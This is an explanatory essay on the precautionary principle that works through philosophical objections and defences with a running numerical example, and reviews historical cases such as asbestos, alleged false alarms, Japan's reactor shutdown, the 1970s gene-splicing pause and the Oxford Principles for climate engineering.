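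Suppose the technology in the example is a vaccine, and the benefit of 10 is the illness it prevents. Deploying it may injure people, never deploying it means more people fall ill, and waiting leaves people unprotected for longer. All four choices in the table carry a possible risk to health, so the strong principle forbids all of them.

Sunstein accepts that weaker versions avoid this problem, but finds them trivial. He argues that a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction changes nothing, because everyone already follows it.

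Alan Randall, an economist, replied that the paralysis objection relies on two unstated assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most legal texts contradict the first assumption, since they require a threat of serious harm. If only a loss of 50 or more counts as serious, a precautionary rule excludes deploying now and deploying blindly after a wait, but permits the study and permanent abandonment.

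The philosopher Daniel Steel denies that the weak version is trivial. A government that follows it cannot use a decision method that gives no answer when probabilities are missing, which excludes ordinary cost-benefit analysis from many decisions. Whether governments have followed it is a historical question, and Steel thinks they often haven't.

Sunstein's objection is decisive against the principle as he defines it. The Wingspread Statement comes close to that definition, because it sets no threshold of seriousness. The objection is much weaker against the Rio Declaration or the European Commission's guidelines. But anyone who defends a precautionary rule still has to show that the precaution doesn't create a danger as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. A threshold of seriousness doesn't help when both dangers exceed it.

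A threshold for harm also needs a threshold for evidence. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a version of precaution as a filter that removes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some limit. With the limit set at −20, the filter leaves the study and permanent abandonment, and the government can then choose the study for its expected value. But almost any option has a minute chance of disaster, so taking "non-zero" literally would remove nearly all of them and bring back the paralysis. Hopster, a philosopher who defends precaution in climate decisions, reports general agreement that only realistic possibilities should count. The European judges similarly refused to count purely hypothetical risks.

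### When should the worst case decide?

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable. Building on the political philosopher John Rawls, he listed four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as follows:

1. The decision-makers cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
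3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The example fails the first condition because the government knows the chance of harm is 10%. Suppose instead that nobody can estimate the chance, that a loss of 50 would be intolerable, and that a gain of 10 would be pleasant but not important. In a choice between deploying now and never deploying, Gardiner's conditions then hold, and the government should not deploy.

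The conditions do not support maximin's odder recommendation to skip the study. The study's worst outcome is a loss of 2, which is not unacceptable, so the third condition fails. Gardiner's version can therefore justify keeping a technology out of use without justifying a refusal to investigate it.

Greg Bognar objected that Gardiner's rule is redundant. If the government has no idea how likely the harm is, it can treat "safe" and "harmful" as equally probable and calculate expected value as usual. Deploying now would be worth 5 − 25 = −20, so the government would refuse, as Gardiner advises. Bognar's method also works outside the narrow range of cases that Gardiner's rule covers. The usual reply is that the 50% is invented. It depends on how many possibilities someone has listed, and if the list had included two kinds of harm and one kind of safety, the chance of harm would have been two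 thirds.

Another criticism is that the four conditions largely settle the decision before the principle is applied. A government that already agrees that the bad outcome is unacceptable, that the threat is credible and that the gains hardly matter would probably not need a principle to decide what to do. This is partly fair, since Gardiner's own example of everyday precaution is buying insurance, which people do without a philosophical principle. But the conditions are useful because they show where opponents disagree. Gardiner thinks the argument about climate change is mostly about which outcomes are unacceptable, and much less about whether to avoid unacceptable outcomes when the odds are unknown.

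*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two often confused reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. Someone may be unable to give sharp probabilities and so decide as if the unfavourable ones were true, or may know the probabilities and still give more weight to the worse scenarios. Gardiner's first condition limits him to the first reason. A government that gives extra weight to large losses could refuse to deploy even if it knew the probability of loss was 10%. If it treats the loss of 50 as if it were 100, for instance, deploying now is worth 9 − 10 = −1.

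Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) instead treats precaution as a pattern from which lawmakers can build many rules. Each rule combines a harm, a level of knowledge and a recommended precaution. For example, a rule might require that if scientists can describe a plausible way for a technology to cause a loss of 50 or more, the technology be postponed until they have studied it.

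Any acceptable rule must also satisfy what Steel calls proportionality, which has two parts, consistency and efficiency. His term applies to the design of the rule, not, as in EU law, to the measure a regulator chooses. A rule is consistent if it does not recommend against the precaution it calls for. Efficiency means choosing, from the precautions the rule can consistently recommend, the one with the smallest loss. Postponing the technology for a study passes the consistency test because it can lose at most 2. A permanent ban also passes, but the study is more efficient because the ban gives up a gain of 10 in the likely event that the technology is safe.

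Suppose the technology is a vaccine again, and an epidemic during the delay could plausibly cause a loss of 50. The rule now recommends both postponing the vaccine and not postponing it. Steel resolves this by raising the level of knowledge the rule requires, but only as much as needed to make the rule consistent. If the rule required experimental evidence instead of a plausible mechanism, and only the danger from the epidemic had such evidence, the rule would no longer recommend postponing the vaccine.

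This answers Sunstein whenever the evidence for the two dangers differs in strength. If the evidence is equally good and the harms are equally bad, adjusting the evidence requirement won't show which danger to act against, and the lawmaker has to compare them directly, with little help from precaution.

### Peterson's incoherence theorem

Sunstein's objection concerns a principle that hardly any philosopher defends. Peterson aimed at all of them. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes, and gave two mathematical proofs. "Fatal" is only a label here for outcomes bad enough to call for precaution. The more general proof has four premises:

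1. **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other option. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. **Trade-offs.** Some increase in the chance of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by making a better non-fatal outcome more likely in place of a worse one. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
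3. **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, nobody should prefer the other.
4. **Ordering.** People can rank all the options, and the ranking does not go round in a circle.

The contradiction comes from combining the first two premises. Suppose the technology comes in two designs, and each may also turn out to be useless but harmless, with a result of 0.

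| | Loses 50 | Yields 0 | Yields 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 5% | 45% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Design B | 10% | 15% | 75% | 2.5 |

Design B is twice as likely to cause the disaster, but also more likely to succeed. A government that accepts the trade-off shown here regards the designs as equally good. If it also counts the extra five percentage points of danger as "sufficiently more likely", the first premise requires it to prefer Design A, which contradicts its judgment that the two are equally good. Peterson's proof requires only that outcomes and likelihoods can be ranked and that some trade-off of this kind exists, so it does not depend on numbers like these.

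Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted the logic of the proof but disputed its premises. His most important objection is to the second, the trade-off premise. The reason for separating fatal outcomes from ordinary ones was that no ordinary benefit makes up for a fatal outcome. Anyone who believes this already rejects the trade-off premise, so the theorem shows only that their view contradicts a premise they never accepted.

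He also objected to Peterson's version of precaution because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use one of two methods. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the first method kills the team in only one situation, which has a 20% chance of arising, while the second kills them in any of five situations, each with a 10% chance. The second method is far more dangerous, with a 50% chance of killing the team. But Peterson's premise implies that the team should use it, because its most likely fatal outcome has only a 10% chance, and no advocate of precaution would agree with that choice.

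Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection was that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can write one. The people who approved chlorofluorocarbons, for example, had not considered damage to the ozone layer.

In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) maintained that each objection has an answer. He argued, among other things, that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes and their likelihoods. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) conceded that such a person could rank the likelihoods, but not necessarily the outcomes, because people may be unable to compare some outcomes however much they learn. He concluded that the theorem helps show where precaution departs from cost-benefit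 analysis, but that the choice between them depends on values, not logic.

Two later papers make this reply harder to defend. Steel had also objected to the trade-off premise on the grounds that, without numbers, nobody can identify a benefit that exactly offsets a catastrophic risk. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows that a much weaker premise is enough, namely that some benefit would make the riskier option at least as good as the safer one. This can be true even if fatal and ordinary outcomes have no common measure.

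This causes trouble when small increases in risk add up, because a government's rankings can become circular. Suppose a government ignores any increase in the chance of disaster below five percentage points. It approves a change that adds one point of danger and enough benefit to be worthwhile, and then approves four more like it. It has judged each new version at least as good as the one before, so the last should be at least as good as the first. But the last is five points more dangerous than the first, so under the precautionary rule it is worse.

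The government could instead ignore catastrophic risks below a fixed level, say 1%. Stefánsson proves that this avoids the circle, but that the government can then no longer judge policies one at a time. An agency might approve a hundred unrelated products, each with a 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each product is below the limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 60%. To apply the rule properly, the agency would have to evaluate all the products it will ever consider as a group, which is impossible.

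*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) shows that the contradiction remains even without dominance, ordering, or the assumption that people can compare all outcomes or all likelihoods. It remains as long as there is at least one pair of options in which the riskier one is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe but is still an acceptable choice.

Boyer-Kassem is right that the theorem does not refute someone who never accepts a catastrophic risk in exchange for ordinary benefits. But Stefánsson considers this position too implausible to discuss seriously, and most defenders of precaution, including Steel, reject it. People regularly accept such trades. Stefánsson's example is artificial intelligence research, which many people support because it could lead to safer roads and better medical diagnoses, even though they have heard warnings of catastrophe. Anyone who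 accepts even one such trade has to say where the precautionary rule stops applying.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and extreme events, and his coauthors defend a strong rule for actions suspected of causing severe harm to health or the environment on a global scale in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). Under this rule, nobody should take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and the burden of proof falls on those who propose it. They call this version "non-naive" because it leaves ordinary local risks to ordinary methods.

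Their reasoning comes from the mathematics of ruin, meaning a total failure after which there is no next round. Suppose that the loss of 50 in the example is ruin, and that a society faces a new technology with the same odds every year. Each deployment has an expected value of 4, so each one passes an ordinary analysis. But the society has only a 35% chance of surviving ten deployments, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 44. In general, if each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is.

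This refutes cost-benefit analysis that considers each decision in isolation, but not expected value itself. The analysis went wrong by counting ruin as a loss of 50, when ruin also destroys everything the society would have gained later. If that future is worth 1,000, a single deployment has an expected value of 9 − 100 = −91, and an ordinary expected value calculation rejects it without a special principle. Taleb and colleagues can still reply that no finite value is right for the loss of everything, or that officials will never estimate it honestly.

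The formula also assumes that each exposure adds a new risk of the same size. In the original example, the 10% may reflect uncertainty about a single fact, whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, it is safe every year, so using it for forty years is hardly more dangerous than using it once. Risks can also fall over time. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%.

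The hardest test for the argument is a case where inaction also carries a risk of ruin. Suppose the society faces a 2% chance of ruin each year from some natural hazard, and the technology would remove the hazard but has a one-off 10% chance of causing ruin itself. Without the technology, the cumulative risk of ruin is 9.6% after five years and 11.4% after six. If there is no third option, anyone who cares about survival beyond the sixth year should prefer to deploy. Taleb's rule forbids deployment, since the technology is nowhere near certain to be safe.

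The rule gives this result because it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action and requires no defence of inaction. If the society also demanded near-certainty that inaction was safe, it would have to reject both courses, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. The argument about ruin is sound, but it implies that a society should keep its total risk of ruin low, whatever the source. This justifies a presumption against new global dangers only when the status quo is fairly safe.

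Solar radiation modification (SRM) may be such a case. Stefánsson imagines a decision-maker who thinks that SRM would make a climate catastrophe less likely but might cause some unforeseen disaster. She cannot quantify either effect, but she could reasonably judge that the reduction in one danger outweighs the increase in the other, or that it does not. Under Taleb's rule she would not have to compare them, but only because the rule leaves out one of the two dangers.

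### The proactionary principle

In the mid-2000s, Max More, a philosopher associated with transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology, proposed a rival rule called the proactionary principle. It starts from the freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. They must count the benefits a restriction would prevent as fully as the harms it would avoid, rely on science instead of public alarm, and keep any restriction in proportion to the size and probability of the harm.

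More's best argument is that some knowledge comes only from using a technology, while precaution depends on being able to study it first. Doctors discovered some blood groups only because they were already giving transfusions. More also argues that the American drug regulator overreacted to a patient's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999. By holding back research across the field, he says, it delayed knowledge that would have made later treatments safer.

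In the example, More is right whenever we would learn nothing by waiting, because deploying now is worth 4 and waiting only 2. He is also right if users would notice the harm early and could withdraw the technology before losing 20. But if we would learn the truth by waiting, a consistent follower of his proactionary principle should wait, since the principle requires counting costs and benefits honestly and the study is worth 7. On a fully specified problem, the principle hardly differs from maximizing expected value.

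When evidence is missing, a technology goes ahead under the proactionary principle until someone makes the case for restricting it, whereas under strong precaution it stays out of use until someone shows that it is safe. The proactionary default works well for small, visible and reversible harms but badly for ruin, because nobody is left to learn from it.

### Which versions survive?

Two versions of precaution fail as general rules. Plain maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, rules out a cheap study that would almost certainly pay for itself. A principle that applies to any possible risk rules out every option. Taleb's rule against risking ruin works only if it also covers the dangers of inaction.

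Peterson's theorems do not apply to the weak version in the Rio Declaration, because it excludes one bad argument and does not select an option. He also allows that precaution may guide what regulators believe, for example by making them more willing to accept a false alarm than to miss a real danger. In the example, unequal losses are enough to justify this preference without a separate principle. Wrongly abandoning a safe technology means a loss of 10, and wrongly using a harmful one means a loss of 50. If there is no chance to study the technology first, the government should abandon it as soon as the probability of harm exceeds one in six.

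Gardiner's version also withstands Peterson's argument, because his second condition excludes the trade-offs on which that argument depends. If people hardly care about gains above a guaranteed minimum, no ordinary gain will compensate them for a risk of catastrophe. But this condition also means that the rule applies to few decisions, and it usually won't cover a technology with large benefits.

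Steel's version is consistent only if he gives up some standard principles of rational choice. He told Stefánsson that he reads the impossibility results as a list of principles he has to reject. That position is coherent, but a lawmaker who adopts it may have to rank options in a circle or refuse trades that most people would accept.

Stewart describes a way to combine caution with trade-offs that has fewer drawbacks, based on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The government first compares the options' expected values under every set of probabilities it considers reasonable, and keeps only the options that are best under at least one set. It then uses caution only to choose among those.

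Suppose that experts put the chance of harm anywhere between 2% and 20%, and that no study is possible. Deploying now is worth 8.8 at the low end and −2 at the high end, while never deploying is worth 0 at either end. Each is best under some reasonable estimate, so both options remain open, and caution favours never deploying. If the experts all agreed on 10%, deploying would be worth 4 and caution would play no part. This form of precaution therefore applies to uncertainty but not to risk, which is left to ordinary calculation.

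The result depends on which experts the government counts. It deploys the technology if it dismisses every estimate above 16%, but not if it accepts even one credible expert's estimate of 20%.

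## How often have early warnings and early restrictions been right?

A precautionary rule can be consistent and still work badly if the warnings that trigger it are usually wrong. Authorities can leave a real danger alone (a false negative) or act against a danger that turns out not to exist (a false positive, or false alarm). Researchers have collected many examples of both, but the way they collected them makes it hard to say how often either happens.

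### Asbestos and the *Late lessons* reports

The best-known collection of false negatives is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which specialists wrote 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, PCBs and overfishing. The agency asked them when the first warnings came, what people did with them, and what the costs and benefits were. It also told them to judge decisions in the spirit of the time instead of with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A second volume in 2013 added 20 case studies, including ones on leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

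Asbestos shows how long a warning can go without an adequate response. The main accounts are *Asbestos* (the agency's chapter by Gee and Greenberg) and *The British approach to asbestos standard setting* (Greenberg, 2004).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1870s | The asbestos industry begins |
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that the dust injures workers and that its particles are sharp and jagged under a microscope |
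| 1906–08 | Reports from England, France and Italy describe severe lung disease in asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A British government study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about two thirds of the longest-serving workers examined |
| 1931 | Britain requires dust controls, but only in manufacturing |
| 1955 | The epidemiologist Richard Doll shows that workers at a British asbestos factory have a high risk of lung cancer |
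| 1959–64 | Researchers link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, including in people who never worked with it |
| 1998–99 | Britain decides to ban white asbestos, and the EU follows a year later with a ban that takes full effect in 2005 |

Other inspectors repeated Deane's warning in 1909 and 1910, and their reports circulated widely among British policymakers. Accounts of the French evidence differ. *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight* reports 50 deaths among women at a textile factory, while a book review in Times Higher Education reports 16 deaths in a factory's first five years. In 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease had been "badly missed".

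Only the first three decades of the asbestos history test the precautionary principle, because from 1930 the British government had good evidence that the dust scarred workers' lungs, and ordinary prevention would have justified strict limits. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. By 1965 the evidence linking asbestos to lung cancer was ten years old, so the estimate reflects the harm from neglecting a known danger more than the harm from waiting for proof.

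Mesothelioma provides a better argument for precaution. The European Environment Agency says it was a case of ignorance before 1959, because nobody knew of the harm or could have estimated its probability. But if strict dust limits had been adopted in 1898 to protect workers' lungs, they would also have prevented some of these cancers. Asbestos disease takes an average of 30 years to show its first signs, according to an EU document on EU Monitor, so another generation of workers will be exposed while a government waits to count the cases.

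The 2001 volume cannot show how often warnings are right, because all of its cases were false negatives. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner report that the editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions, but no suitable ones emerged.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner looked for the missing examples. Their chapter builds on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works.

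They then compared each claim with reviews by international scientific bodies, or with national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

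The chapter assigns a category to each of the 88 cases, which gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
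| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four false alarms were American. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that does not matter in humans. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve the irradiation of other foods. In 1971 the agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop again, but the heavy losses did not recur.

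The fourth, the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, was the most harmful. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never openly discussed the idea. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

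Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was clearly wrong given the science of the time. Their view is fair about making the vaccine, but less convincing about giving it to everyone straight away. Storing the vaccine would have left open whether to use it, though officials feared that distribution would then take too long.

Of the four cases, only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product or technology. The other two were government programmes to prepare for a natural threat. The review therefore identified two unnecessary restrictions among the 88 alleged false alarms on the critics' lists, which also included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Such lists need to be checked item by item before they are used as evidence of over-regulation.

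The 88 cases are not a sample of precautionary measures, so the four genuine false alarms among them do not show that about 5% of such measures are false alarms. Even within the list, 32 cases had no verdict and 11 involved no regulation. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four genuine false alarms, one case in eight was a false alarm. That proportion depends on a demanding test of harmlessness. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A harmless product can therefore stay in the "uncertain" category for decades.

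The "real risk" category can also be disputed. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real, even where nobody had shown actual or potential harm. The category includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could reclassify them. But they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with false negatives. Their method cannot establish this because they did not count false negatives in the same way.

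### Successes and losses that leave no trace

A fairer count would also be hard to make because successful precaution leaves little evidence. Suppose a regulator bans a food dye that would have caused 50 cancers a year. The people who would have fallen ill never find out, and scientists may stop studying the dye because nobody eats it any more, so the ban may look unnecessary.

Lost benefits are just as hard to see. If a regulator delays a good medicine, patients die of a disease they already had, and their families have no reason to blame the delay. The swine flu programme is unusually well documented partly because its victims could blame a vaccine and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

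Even a complete count of mistakes would not show whether the authorities had decided well, because some mistakes do more damage than others. With the payoffs used earlier, a technology brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 50 if it is harmful. If a government gives up five such technologies, each with a 20% chance of harm and no possibility of further study, it will on average avoid one loss of 50 and forgo four gains of 10. On average, four of the five restrictions will have been unnecessary, but the government will still be better off by 10 than if it had allowed all five.

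Researchers can avoid choosing memorable cases by sampling at random. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, did this to find out whether Europe is more precautionary than the United States. It compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and scored which of the two regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

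Averaged over all the risks and years, Europe and the United States did not differ significantly in strictness. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990, but for most risks their relative position did not change. The book's case studies are similarly mixed. Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine particles in the air and the spread of mad cow disease through blood donations.

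The political scientist David Vogel studied a smaller set of issues and did find a general trend towards more precaution in Europe and less in the United States, with exceptions on both sides. The two findings can both be true if Europe became stricter mainly about controversial risks, which make up a small part of a random sample. The random sample is better evidence about regulation as a whole, but it only compares how strict the rules were, so we can't tell from it whether either side was right.

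### The cost of closing Japan's reactors

Most arguments about the downsides of precaution rely on what might have happened without it. The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 gave economists an unusual chance to measure them. Japan's other reactors shut down over the following 14 months, and most stayed closed for years while the government introduced new safety rules. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

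Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied how the higher prices affected health. Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had depended more on nuclear power than others. They first estimated how much less electricity people used as prices rose, then tested whether more people died in very cold weather, when heating matters most. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which had 28% of the population.

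Neidell and colleagues put deaths from the accident at 1,362, counting 1,232 from the evacuation and a cited projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The estimate of deaths from the shutdown is slightly lower than this for the cities alone, but rises to about 4,600 if the same death rate applied to the rest of the country. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the estimate to places the data don't cover, where climate, housing and age structure may differ.

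A bigger problem with the comparison is that closing the other reactors could not undo the Fukushima accident or prevent the deaths it caused. The shutdown's benefit was avoiding the harm from any further accidents that would have happened if the reactors had kept running, and nobody observed that harm. If the chance of another serious accident was small, the shutdown was probably a mistake, but the study does not estimate that chance. The evacuation deaths are also an awkward measure of the danger of nuclear power, since the evacuation was itself a precaution against radiation.

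The estimate is also incomplete because it counts only deaths from higher prices and leaves out those from air pollution caused by the extra fossil fuel. Including them would make the shutdown look worse. However, the government could have kept the reactors closed and subsidised heating for vulnerable people, which would have reduced the deaths but cost taxpayers money. Japan also ran campaigns to save electricity in those years. Comparing regions helps to separate their effect from that of prices, but may not do so completely.

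The economists retitled the journal version *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021). Its abstract no longer mentions the precautionary principle or states that the shutdown killed more people than the accident, though the text keeps the comparison. The new title fits the evidence better. The study gives good reason to think that a precaution can kill people by raising their electricity bills, and that a government should check for this before it acts.

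### The pause on gene splicing

The early history of genetic engineering shows how a government can impose a restriction while the evidence is poor and relax it later. The case is still influential. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares calls for a moratorium on some AI research to the calls to suspend gene-splicing experiments. Scientists also chose Asilomar for a 2010 conference on climate intervention to recall the episode.

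In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which normally lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

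In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The scientists urged caution, but not a halt, for a third kind, which used other animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting.

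About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with safeguards that matched the estimated danger. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They recommended that a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remain on hold.

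The NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments. Researchers with NIH grants had to follow them, while private companies could choose whether to do so.

Researchers also tested the danger. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, and further revisions had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, so the technology reached patients within a few years despite the restrictions.

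By Hansen and Tickner's definition, at least some of these restrictions look like false alarms, but recombinant DNA isn't among their 88 cases, although genetically modified organisms are, in the "uncertain" category. This supports the suspicion that their list misses unnecessary precautions that caused little lasting controversy. The pause was still reasonable, because it delayed a limited set of experiments while the scientists learned how dangerous the work was, and waiting is most valuable when it allows that kind of learning. Some participants disagreed, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and attacked the rules as a waste of time.

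Other critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers of Asilomar had also limited the discussion mainly to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Berg defended the narrow agenda, saying the participants had only a few days to reach an agreement. That is a good reason to concentrate on safety at the meeting, but it does not explain why the larger questions should have waited until the research had resumed.

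In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the more hazardous recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of nonspecialist residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In early 1977 the board recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council agreed. Lay people who could have refused the research reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists, though the council had asked the board only about the danger to public health.

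## What do the Oxford Principles for climate engineering say?

Senator Kennedy objected to the pause on gene splicing because of who had made the decision. The Oxford Principles are an attempt to work out who should decide about climate engineering, and on what conditions, while most of its techniques are still speculative.

In September 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on climate engineering. It concluded that the acceptability of these techniques would depend as much on social, legal and political issues as on science and engineering, and it called for rules to guide both research and any use. A parliamentary committee followed this up with a short inquiry, which led to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The Regulation of Geoengineering* (2010). In December 2009 five academics sent the committee a memorandum. They were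 Steve Rayner, Julian Savulescu and Tim Kruger in Oxford, Catherine Redgwell at University College London and Nick Pidgeon at Cardiff. Rayner and Redgwell had also worked on the Royal Society's report. Their memorandum proposed five principles:

1. Regulate climate engineering as a public good.
2. Let the public take part in decisions about it.
3. Disclose research plans and publish all results.
4. Have independent bodies assess the impacts.
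5. Put governance in place before deployment.

The memorandum explained each principle in only a sentence or two. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues later set out the reasoning behind them in *The Oxford Principles* (2013) and added that all five have equal status.

### How politicians and scientists received them

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee endorsed the principles in March 2010 as "a sound foundation" for regulation, but wanted the first, second and fourth worked out in more detail. It urged the government to press for rules through the United Nations, based on the five principles and four additions of its own: decisions made on the best evidence, the ability to respond quickly, flexibility, and a ban on military use.

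The government was more reserved. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) welcomed the principles as an outline whose details needed more discussion, and considered it premature for governments to negotiate regulations. The University of Oxford's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, a case study of the university's own influence, claims that the government accepted the principles as policy. This is an overstatement, because the government "broadly" agreed with the fifth principle and kept exceptions to the third.

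Scientists discussed the principles in March 2010 at a climate intervention conference in Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. Rayner and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that the conference "generally endorsed" the principles. The organisers then drew on them in making five recommendations for research.

### The first four principles

Under the first principle, companies may develop and even deliver a technique, but public bodies must regulate it in the public interest. This rests on humanity's common interest in a stable climate. Rayner and colleagues leave open what it means to benefit everyone. If SRM would make nine countries better off but bring drought to a tenth, a rule that nobody may end up worse off would allow the programme only if the tenth were fully compensated. A weaker test, which economists call Kaldor-Hicks, requires only that the nine gain enough that they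 *could* compensate the tenth, even if they never do.

Much of the early argument was about patents. The five academics warned in a second memorandum that patents could encourage companies to hide bad results, create lobbies for particular techniques and let patent holders charge for access. They did not want to ban patents altogether, and later proposed a presumption against exclusive private control. David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, doubted that companies would invest in capturing carbon dioxide without patents, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee shared his concern. Both sides may be right about different techniques, since carbon capture needs a lot of capital, while some estimates suggest that stratospheric particles would be cheap enough for a single country to deploy.

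Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière object to the term "public good" in a 2018 paper reprinted in *The Ethics of “Geoengineering” the Global Climate*. In everyday speech the term can mean any public concern. To an economist it means something that people can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be excluded, such as the light from a lighthouse. A cooler climate fits the economist's definition, but it would not benefit a country that stands to gain from warming, and that country could not opt out.

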